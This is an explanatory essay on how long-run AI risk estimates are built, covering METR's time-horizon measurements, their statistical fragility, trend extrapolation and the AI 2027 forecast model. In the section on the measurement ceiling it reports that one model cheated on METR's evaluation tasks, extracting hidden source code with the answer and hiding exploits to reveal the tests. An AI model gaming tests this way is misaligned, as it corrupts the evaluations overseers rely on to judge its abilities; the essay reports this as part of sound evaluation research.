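# Long-run AI risk estimates and the limits of extrapolating from measured capability

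## What a long-run AI risk estimate is made of

A long-run AI risk estimate gives the probability that artificial intelligence will cause some very large harm over a span of decades, usually as a percentage with a date, such as "a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100". Researchers, forecasters and company executives publish such figures, and their estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 range from almost nothing to more than one in ten. The difference matters to governments, which face what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks comes in slowly, so a government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, and one that waits for proof may leave its people exposed. A percentage helps with this decision only to the extent that the reasoning behind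 it is sound.

### The chain behind the number

Nobody can observe the year 2100, so every such figure starts from something people can observe now and gets the rest of the way by inference. Written out in full, the reasoning has five links:

1. a measurement of what present AI systems can do;
2. a projection of that measurement into the future;
3. a step from what the systems can do to what changes in society;
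4. a step from those changes to catastrophe;
5. a probability for the whole.

Few forecasters write down all five links. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, looked at the written rationales from a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk. They found forecasters working without quantitative models, especially when estimating the fourth link, how badly things would go once powerful AI existed.

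Only the first two links have data. Researchers often measure an AI system by its time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert working time, that the system can complete at a stated success rate. Bengio and colleagues put the 80% time horizon for software tasks at about 30 minutes in late 2025 and say it had doubled roughly every seven months over the previous six years. Extending that trend, they project a horizon of several hours by 2027 or 2028 and several days by the end of the decade. The projection assumes that the doubling continues, and it does not cover jobs, weapons or governments.

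*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and the authors checked, separates three events that people tend to treat as having one date. First, a capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Later, firms build it into ordinary products and work. Later still, its effects show up in productivity, labour markets or national security. A researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right. The gaps between these events can be short, and they may not matter much if a dangerous capability does harm before most people have access to it.

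The best-known version of the fourth link goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014. El Louadi, a critic of the argument, splits it into three claims in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025): AI designs better AI in an accelerating loop, known as an intelligence explosion; the loop produces superintelligence; and the superintelligence is lethally misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals incompatible with human survival. Other routes to catastrophe exist, such as people using AI to develop a biological weapon. An estimate for one route doesn't cover all of them, and it is often unclear which one a speaker has in mind.

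Anyone who pictures AI as it was in 2024 or 2025 will start this chain from outdated capabilities. In December 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out long pieces of work with little supervision, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. "Often" is a looser standard than 80%, but a day is still much longer than 30 minutes. AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. It has also solved some well-known open problems in mathematics. Performance is still uneven across kinds of work, and the methods for aligning and monitoring these models are imperfect.

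### What the words refer to

Much of the disagreement about dates arises because forecasters are predicting different events. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, and Sarma and colleagues treat it as a family of related concepts. One is a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Another is a system with the cognitive range of a well-educated adult, which one research team turned into a percentage score (GPT-4 got 27%, GPT-5 got 57%). "Transformative AI" is defined by its effect on the world, which must be at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's, rather than by its abilities.

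Forecast dates depend heavily on how the milestone is defined. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that 69-year gap is reasonable, since automating all labour takes deployment as well as ability. But Sarma and colleagues find that different wordings of the same definition can change answers by ten to fifteen years.

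Superintelligence means AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is a higher threshold than any of the definitions above, and a system could count as AGI under several of them yet fall well short of superintelligence.

An estimate also needs to distinguish between kinds of harm. One kind is systemic risk, a term from finance, where the worry was that one failing bank would bring down others. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) cites a standard definition from finance, the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". The paper draws four features of such a risk from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems. The harm is large in scale, can exceed the sum of the individual injuries, may be irreversible, and spreads through connections that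 make its course hard to predict. A language model with a consistent bias would pose a systemic risk if enough employers and lenders relied on it. In this general sense, systemic risk from AI is the risk of large-scale harm across society from highly capable systems.

The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a narrower sense, for risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through foreseeable damage to such things as health, security or fundamental rights, and it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain. Recital 110, which *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) quotes, gives examples including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and harm to democratic processes. Article 51 sets out when a general-purpose model counts as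 a model "with systemic risk". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models have shown, and the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

Hacker and colleagues object that the legal definition ties the risk to the most advanced models, when a smaller model deep inside critical infrastructure could do the same damage. They have a point about the concept, but the definition is useful in practice because companies can use it to determine whether they have duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that the EU's code of practice always requires providers to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

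A systemic risk need not be a catastrophe. Forecasters usually define catastrophe by a death toll, and the threshold in the 2022 tournament was a tenth of humanity dying within five years. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The same person can, without contradiction, give a 10% chance to catastrophe and 1% to existential catastrophe, so a bare "10% chance of catastrophe" doesn't tell the listener which kind is meant.

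### Degrees of belief and how to score them

A probability for a one-off event is a degree of belief. Someone who gives an event a 10% probability should consider a ticket worth $10 if it pays $100 when the event happens and nothing otherwise. Two people can look at the same evidence and hold different degrees of belief without either making an arithmetic error. Both can check their probabilities against outcomes, where there are any.

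One check is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of ten events, about one should occur. But it takes many more than ten resolved forecasts to tell good calibration from luck. Even if the events are independent and 10% is exactly right for each, there is a 35% chance that none happens (0.9 to the tenth power) and a 19% chance that exactly two do.

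Calibration is also not enough. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in some city. A forecaster who announces "30%" every morning has perfect calibration and is of no use to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella. Scoring rules deal with this by grading each forecast once the outcome is known. Write p for the stated probability, and let o be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For a single forecast,

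Brier score = (p − o)²

Logarithmic score = −ln(p) if the event happened, −ln(1 − p) if it did not

Both scores are penalties here, so lower is better (some people flip the sign of the logarithmic score), and a forecaster's overall score is the average across forecasts. For a forecast of 10%, the Brier score is 0.01 and the logarithmic score about 0.11 if the event does not happen. If it does, they are 0.81 and about 2.30. The two rules differ most at the extremes. A forecaster who gave 0% to something that then happens gets a Brier score of 1 and an infinite logarithmic score.

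The forecaster who says 30% every day averages a Brier score of 0.21. A second forecaster says 80% on a third of days and 5% on the rest, is perfectly calibrated at both levels, and averages about 0.085. Under both rules, forecasters also get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes the probability is 10% and says so expects a Brier score of 0.09. Saying 0% would raise that to 0.10, and saying 30% would raise it to 0.13.

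### Base rates and particulars

There are two broad ways to estimate a risk. The first is to look at how often similar things have happened. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a car insurer, which looks at past accidents among similar drivers, such as those in the same city, and narrows the group by age or type of car when it knows more. The set of past cases is the reference class, and the frequency of the event within it is the base rate. The second way is to reason from how the particular thing works and what would have to go wrong.

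Most good forecasts mix the two, and choosing a reference class always takes some judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on whether Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever left, but one could class an exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion, and each class has its own base rate. Asteroid impacts are an easier case because astronomers have recorded thousands of small ones, and physics relates an asteroid's size to how often one that size arrives. Astronomers can therefore estimate the frequency of an impact that nobody has seen.

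Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither way works for extinction by AI. The candidate reference classes (animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution, accidents with mass deaths) have no bearing on whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it, and no theory lets us calculate the risk as physics does for asteroids. This argument is strong for the fourth link but much weaker for the first two, where there are years of measurements and many earlier technology trends to compare them with. A single percentage for the whole chain therefore mixes parts that rest on data with parts that rest mostly on judgment, without showing how much of each it contains.

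### Overreach in both directions

A claim overreaches when it is more confident or more specific than its evidence allows. The claim that AI could cause a catastrophe this century is vague, so it does not need very good evidence, but the claim that AI will almost certainly end humanity within ten years needs strong evidence for every step in the argument and a reason to expect it that soon.

Dismissals can be overstated in the same way. El Louadi argues that sixty years have passed since Good's paper without anyone observing an intelligence explosion, and that the rising cost of progress ends up "fundamentally refuting the core mechanism". How much the sixty years count depends on how likely an explosion was by now if the theory is right. Suppose someone puts the chance of an intelligence explosion this century at 20%, and thinks that if one is coming, there was a 10% chance of seeing it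 by 2025. Not having seen it should lower their estimate to about 18%, which is an update towards scepticism, as El Louadi asks for, but far from a refutation.

People make this mistake most often about trends. Predicting that a trend will stop is as much an extrapolation as predicting that it will continue, though people often treat it as the cautious default. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-shaped curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models and found that its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up, was in June 2025. They wrote that data alone cannot rule out either a plateau or further exponential growth, and they offered a mechanism for the plateau. The blogger Scott Alexander discussed their curve that May in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, and by his account the next model released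 already went against it. He compares this to yearly energy forecasts that solar installation was about to level off, and to repeated United Nations projections that falling birth rates would flatten.

Trends do stop, of course. The OECD drew up four scenarios for AI progress to 2030, which Bengio and colleagues print with a historical precedent for each:

| AI progress to 2030 | Precedent |
|---|---|
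| Stalls | Passenger aircraft speed, which climbed from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots |
| Slows | Antibiotic discovery, which slowed after the 1960s |
| Continues | Computing power on chips, which doubled about every two years for five decades |
| Accelerates | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020, which improved faster than exponentially |

All four precedents are real, and anyone can pick the one that supports their view. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* similarly spreads its planning across scenarios in which AI progress has slowed, continued or accelerated.

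To support a prediction that the trend in AI capability will continue or level off, a forecaster needs some knowledge of what drives it. An epidemiologist can say roughly when an outbreak will peak from how fast the infection spreads and how many people remain susceptible. Some of the equivalent knowledge exists for AI. Bengio and colleagues report analyses in which the computing power behind each leading model could keep growing at its current rate until about 2030 without hitting a fundamental limit in chips or energy. They also warn that scaling laws, the observed relationship between computing power and model performance, may break down beyond the tested range. Someone who predicts a plateau in 2027 should be able to say which input will run out or which relationship will fail, and someone who predicts that the trend will continue to 2035 should be able to say where the chips, money and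 new ideas will come from.

For a forecaster who knows nothing about the causes of a trend, Alexander proposes Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that means expecting the trend to last about as long again as it has so far. If the current era of AI began in 2019, it is seven years old, and the chance that it ends within two more years is 1 − 7/9, or about 22%. The rule is only a starting point, and its result depends on the chosen start date. If the era began in 2017, which Alexander also considers, the chance is 18%. The rule also can't be used to estimate how capable AI will be when the trend bends, and the later links of the chain depend on that.

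## Measuring what AI can do now, and where the measurement runs out

Most current forecasts of powerful AI start from the time horizon, which the research non-profit METR measures for leading models. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the measure because ordinary test scores are hard to interpret. A model that scores 70% on a benchmark has beaten one that scored 60%, but neither score shows what work the model could do. A time horizon is given in hours of human labour, which are easier to picture.

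### From tasks to a time horizon

The method starts with a set of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, which take humans from about a second to more than 20 hours each. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. A typical task is to write a working function or train a classifier, and a program marks the result as a pass or a fail.

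METR then sets a length for each task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the task as fast as they can. The length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. When a task has no usable human time, METR uses an expert's estimate instead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical re-analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian (2026), reports that 29% of the tasks rely on such estimates.

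The AI model gets the same instructions and a set of software tools, and tries each task several times, typically six or eight. METR fits a curve to the passes and failures. METR wrote it out in a March 2026 analysis of its own assumptions:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the length of the task and p is the predicted chance that the model succeeds at it. The fit chooses the other two numbers, h and β, separately for each model, so as to make the observed results as likely as possible. (Tasks from a large family of similar ones get less weight.) When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

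t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The hours in a 12-hour horizon refer to human labour, as METR (2026) explained in a January 2026 note about misreadings of the measure. People often think the model can work alone for 12 hours, but AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every task of that length. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes under its older set of tasks. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

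### A worked example

In March 2026 the longest horizon on METR's chart belonged to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours for 50% success. Its 80% horizon was far shorter, and 1.1 hours is close enough for an illustration. For p = 0.8, the term 1/p − 1 is 1/4, so

1.1/12 = (1/4)^(1/β), which gives 1/β ≈ 1.72 and β ≈ 0.58.

For p = 0.99 the term is about 0.0101, and the 99% horizon is

12 hours × 0.0101^1.72 ≈ 16 seconds.

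Taken literally, the fitted curve implies that a model that completes half of all 12-hour tasks is only 99% reliable on tasks that take a person 16 seconds. AI agents do sometimes fail at easy tasks, but the figure mostly reflects the shape of the curve. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so the same slope has to describe one-minute tasks and ten-hour tasks. It predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, and when the model fails a few of them, the only way to fit those failures is to flatten the whole curve. This raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

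METR showed the effect by replacing every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks under 15 minutes with a success and fitting the curve again. This hypothetical model is strictly better than the real one, yet its 50% horizon came out lower, at 9 hours instead of 12. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over 2 hours. Putting those two figures into the formula gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, roughly fifteen times the original, even though the model's performance on long tasks is unchanged.

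METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, no model could reach 99%. This gap matters for estimating risk because whether a company can leave an AI system unsupervised depends on how rarely it fails, which METR's fitted curve can't show. The curve also gives Opus 4.6 a one-in-three chance of completing a 40-hour task, although none of METR's tasks was longer than 30 hours.

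### How far the number moves

The March analysis worked out how the results would have changed if METR had made different choices. Opus 4.6's result was the most sensitive to those choices because the model was closest to the limit of what the task set could measure.

| Analysis | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| No failures on tasks under 15 minutes | 9 h |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min |
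| Correction for noisy task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 h 20 min |

The biggest source of uncertainty is which tasks are in the set. METR estimates this uncertainty by randomly resampling its task families, tasks and attempts, and refitting the curve each time. The resulting interval often runs from half the estimate to double it, but is much wider for Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives that interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

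Revising the task set can change a model's estimated horizon substantially. When METR went from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though the models had not changed. The software through which a model works on the tasks also has some effect. On identical tasks, GPT-4o had a horizon of 9 minutes in METR's old system and 6 minutes in the new one, but the difference was smaller for most models.

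Task lengths are also uncertain, and METR's usual intervals don't include that uncertainty. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. A task guessed at 8 hours could therefore easily take 2 hours or 32. The estimates for the longest tasks are probably too high, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, and that inflates the horizons of the best models. To gauge the size of the error, METR added more noise, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The result suggested that the leading models' horizons should be about 30% shorter, but METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60%.

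Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raises 80% horizons by up to 100%. The version with one slope for all models best predicted results on task families left out of the fit, and it puts Opus 4.6's horizon well below 12 hours. METR had also mistakenly included an extra term in the fit that flattened every curve, and correcting this in March cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%.

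About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so a developer could have trained a model on them, and METR recalculated the results without them. For most models the 50% horizon moved by 5 to 10%. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning problems on which it had done far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised those problems. They are optimisation problems, which Opus 4.6 is unusually good at. METR's explanation is that a few tasks can change a result this much. That seems right, and it is a good reason to quote the 12-hour estimate with its confidence interval.

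Every alternative in the table lowers the estimate, but other corrections raise it. METR averages the times of only the successful human attempts, so a task that most human testers failed can look as short as one that everyone finished. When the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for failed attempts in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, horizons rose by 28 to 47%. The same analysis found that a systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3.

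If the starting figure is double the true value, a forecast from a trend that doubles every four months will be four months too early. That error is small next to the other uncertainties in a date ten years off, but a factor of two is large for a decision that depends on what a model can do today.

### The ceiling

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails. Time Horizon 1.1 has only 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and METR has human completion times for just 5 of them. Once a model passes most of those 31, the few it still fails determine the estimate, and the data barely constrain the upper end of the confidence interval.

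METR reached that point in May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. It reported a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and put a notice on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

The next month brought a worse problem. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in its standard setup. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others it hid exploits inside its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. The horizon then depended on how METR scored those attempts:

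| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | – |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. This is a sensible way to judge one model, but it reverses the usual inference, in which measurements establish the trend. If a later model jumped far above the trend, an evaluator who reasoned this way would be slow to believe it.

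METR published new measurements with longer tasks on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers public models and abilities that could speed up AI research itself. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information, a technology news outlet, that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is longer than anything in Time Horizon 1.1, so the new tasks have raised the limit of what can be measured. Their length is also harder to establish. Each successful human attempt at a 40-hour task takes someone a working week, and if expert guesses are no better here than they were for the older tasks, a task guessed at 40 hours could take 10 or 160.

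### What the tasks leave out

Even a precise time horizon would describe only a certain kind of work. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and clearly specified so that it can compare people and AI fairly, but most real work is neither. METR's testers also lack an employee's knowledge of the code, the customers, and what the team tried last year, and METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. A two-hour task is one that would take such a person two hours, but someone who knew the project might need much less.

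Real work is also messier. It involves other people, and often nobody can write a program that decides whether the result is good. Kwa and colleagues found that AI agents did worse on the messier tasks in their original set. METR later found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test, since code can pass every test and still be unacceptable to colleagues.

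Time horizons also differ between fields. METR has found similar exponential trends outside software, but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A claim such as "AI has a time horizon of a week" is therefore incomplete without the kind of task and the success rate.

The November update covered some of what the earlier sets left out. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes two tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This is probably because developers improve their models through reinforcement learning, which rewards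 successful attempts. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or takes years to confirm.

Two tasks are weak evidence about judgment in general, but they bear on an assumption that many forecasts rely on. Designing a useful test is part of AI research, and extrapolating from coding tasks to fully automated research assumes that AI will acquire such skills on about the same schedule as coding skills.

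### Hours, points and what they measure

A test has construct validity, a term from psychology, if it measures what people take it to measure. The time horizon's construct validity depends on whether tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian checked this with item-response theory, a statistical method used in many standardised exams to estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. They used the results of 26 AI models to estimate how hard each of the 228 tasks was for AI, then compared that difficulty with how long the task takes people.

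Longer tasks are generally harder for AI, and the correlation is strong overall. Between 2 and 30 minutes, however, the relationship is nearly flat, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase. The horizon of leading models grew from about 4 minutes with GPT-4 in 2023 to about an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Much of that range is in the flat stretch, so some of the growth took less improvement than the chart suggests.

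Lewis (2026) argues more broadly, in *General capability*, that no measure of AI capability has a unit like the degree Celsius, which represents the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale. On this view, claims that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting a wall" reflect the choice of measure as much as the AI. The objection is sound for general capability but has less force against claims about hours, because the length of task a model can finish matters to an employer whether or not each extra hour reflects an equal gain in ability.

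The main alternative to measuring capability in hours is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The index combines many benchmarks into one scale. It too uses item-response theory, which can compare two models that have never taken the same test, provided that other models link the tests they did take. The index therefore depends less on one organisation's tasks, and new tests can replace old ones as models max them out. But the result is harder to interpret, as Nguyen and Fithian point out. The points on such a scale have no outside meaning, much as a temperature scale can put its zero anywhere, so a gain of ten points shows that a model has improved relative to others but not what it can now do.

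Pooling benchmarks doesn't remove the blind spots they share, either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a November 2026 test in which Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two models at the top of its index.

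## Projecting the trend: why different curves fit the same data

To turn a series of time horizons into a date, a forecaster has to choose a curve. On an exponential curve the doubling time stays constant. On a superexponential curve each doubling takes less time than the one before. An S-shaped curve looks exponential at first and then flattens as it nears a ceiling. Here is what happens when all three start from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months:

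| Months from start | S-curve with a 100-hour ceiling | Exponential | Superexponential (each doubling 10% shorter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | 2.4 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 9 hours | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 39 hours | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |
| 44 | 69 hours | 220 hours | 19 billion hours |

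From a year before the start to a year after it, the curves stay within a factor of 1.4 of each other. That difference is well within METR's usual confidence intervals, so two years of measurements would not be enough to distinguish the curves. At 36 months, the highest curve is about 250 times the lowest.

A forecast that uses the right family of curve can still be far off, because a small error in the growth rate compounds. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of METR's horizons at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. If two forecasters start from the same horizon but one uses 210 days and the other 135, their forecasts will differ by a factor of 2 after one year and a factor of 28 after five. Measuring today's models more precisely would hardly help, because the forecasters disagree about whether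 the recent pace will last, and only later data can show that.

Forecasts one year ahead can also be wrong. In January 2026 Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied a 50% horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and raised the forecast to 24 hours in case growth had sped up. By March METR had measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra already thought the forecast was much too low. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the "continuation of trend" figures Todd published in March 2025 were also too low.

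Company revenue is a good check on naive projection because its ceiling is roughly known. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Anthropic's annualised revenue had been growing tenfold each year and had reached the $10 billion range by early 2026. World GDP is a little over $100 trillion, about ten thousand times as much. If revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would equal world GDP by early 2030. A trend fitted to a short burst in which revenue doubled every two months would reach that level in spring 2028.

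An absurd sales projection could fit the recent figures perfectly. People reject it because customers have only so much money, a limit that isn't in the figures. AI Futures Project, which uses revenue as one of its inputs, assumes growth of five to seven times a year because it expects a slowdown. Nobody knows of a similar ceiling for time horizons, so a bad projection of them does not look absurd.

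### The model behind *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. They considered that the most likely single year, though their median dates were somewhat later. The story drew on a timeline model for the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, examined the model and its code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

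The simpler of its two methods starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. Each forecaster then chose the horizon at which AI would count as a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland chose 10 years of human work and Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 months. Each put about 40% probability on exponential growth and about 40% on superexponential growth, in which every doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The code added a few months for the coder to become cheap, then shortened the total time to account for AI's help with research. It ran many times with randomly drawn inputs to produce a spread of dates.

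The superexponential curve has an odd property. If T is the first doubling time and a is the fraction by which each doubling shrinks, then n doublings take

t = T(1 − (1 − a)^n)/a

However large n gets, t never exceeds T/a. With T at 4.5 months and a at 0.1, that limit is 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite 45 months after the start. The formula does not include the starting horizon. titotal credits a Reddit user with rerunning the simulation after cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, a factor of 60 billion. The most likely arrival date was still in 2026, and the median was 2035.

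The threshold makes little difference either. Jurkovic's and Lifland's thresholds differ by a factor of 80. On this curve, before any allowance for AI's help with research, AI would cross the lower one after about 29 months and the higher one after about 37. On an exponential curve with the same initial doubling time, the gap would be 28 months instead of 8. So the quantity METR measured barely affected the superexponential forecast, which depended mostly on the initial doubling time of 4.5 months and the 10%. The original model treated the 10% as certain. At 5%, the horizon would have become infinite after 90 months.

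AI 2027 gave several reasons for expecting superexponential growth. One was that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about half as hard as going from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks, since a person who can manage a week's project has most of the skills for a year's. This is consistent with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last, because each jump is about six doublings and 0.9 to the sixth power is about a half. But titotal doubted that skills carry over this way for language models, which learn from examples and have far fewer examples of year-long projects. Another reason was that growth had been faster since 2024, but that is equally good evidence for a new, faster exponential.

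The paper also argued that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them, which would have the opposite effect. If older models were released seven months after training and newer ones after one month, the release dates are closer together than the advances were, and progress was slower than the chart suggests.

Even the "exponential" option was superexponential in practice, because the code applied the research speed-up to every curve. When titotal ran that part of the code backwards, the result implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up from AI tools was 3 to 30%.

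The authors' preferred method began with RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. They fitted an S-curve to AI scores on it to estimate when AI would match the best human. A free fit put the curve's ceiling close to the scores AI had already reached, so the authors set the ceiling themselves, a third above their estimate of the best human's score. This was reasonable in itself, since early data give almost no indication of where an S-curve will flatten. However, titotal found that the code never used the result. The forecasters had entered their own dates instead, and Lifland said the fit had "informed" those dates.

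To show how little the data constrained the choice of curve, titotal drew six that someone could defend, and read off when each would reach the two thresholds for a superhuman coder:

| Story | 1.5-month threshold | 10-year threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential, each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s superexponential with Jurkovic's inputs | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
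| Exponential at the faster 2024–25 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gently accelerating curve fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| S-curve that flattens at 10 hours | never | never |

The two fastest projections have since proved wrong, because no reliable measurement in mid-2026 was anywhere near an 80% horizon of 1.5 months. The remaining four still range from 2027 to never.

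### Replies and revisions

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. They dropped the argument about release dates and agreed to correct a widely shared graph that did not match the model's typical output. Lifland's revised model used a range of values instead of a fixed 10%. Its median arrival date for superhuman coders moved to 2029 or 2030, depending on the method, but it still gave a 25 to 40% chance that they would arrive by the end of 2027.

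Lifland defended the forecast's method in a reply that thezvi's *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* quotes at length. Lifland argued that nobody could yet check every part of such a model against data without leaving out important factors, so forecasters should fill the gaps with judgment, and that a "least bad" model was worth publishing. Lifland added that without any built-in superexponential growth, the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 would fall a good deal but stay above 10%.

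The blogger thezvi agreed that the inputs needed more uncertainty but pointed out that this would make very early dates more likely as well as very late ones. On the nanosecond test, thezvi argued that the curve was meant to describe growth from 2025 onwards, so it naturally breaks when someone starts it at a different date. That is a fair defence of the code, but it does not answer the larger complaint that a reader who saw METR's data on the chart would think the data had produced the date.

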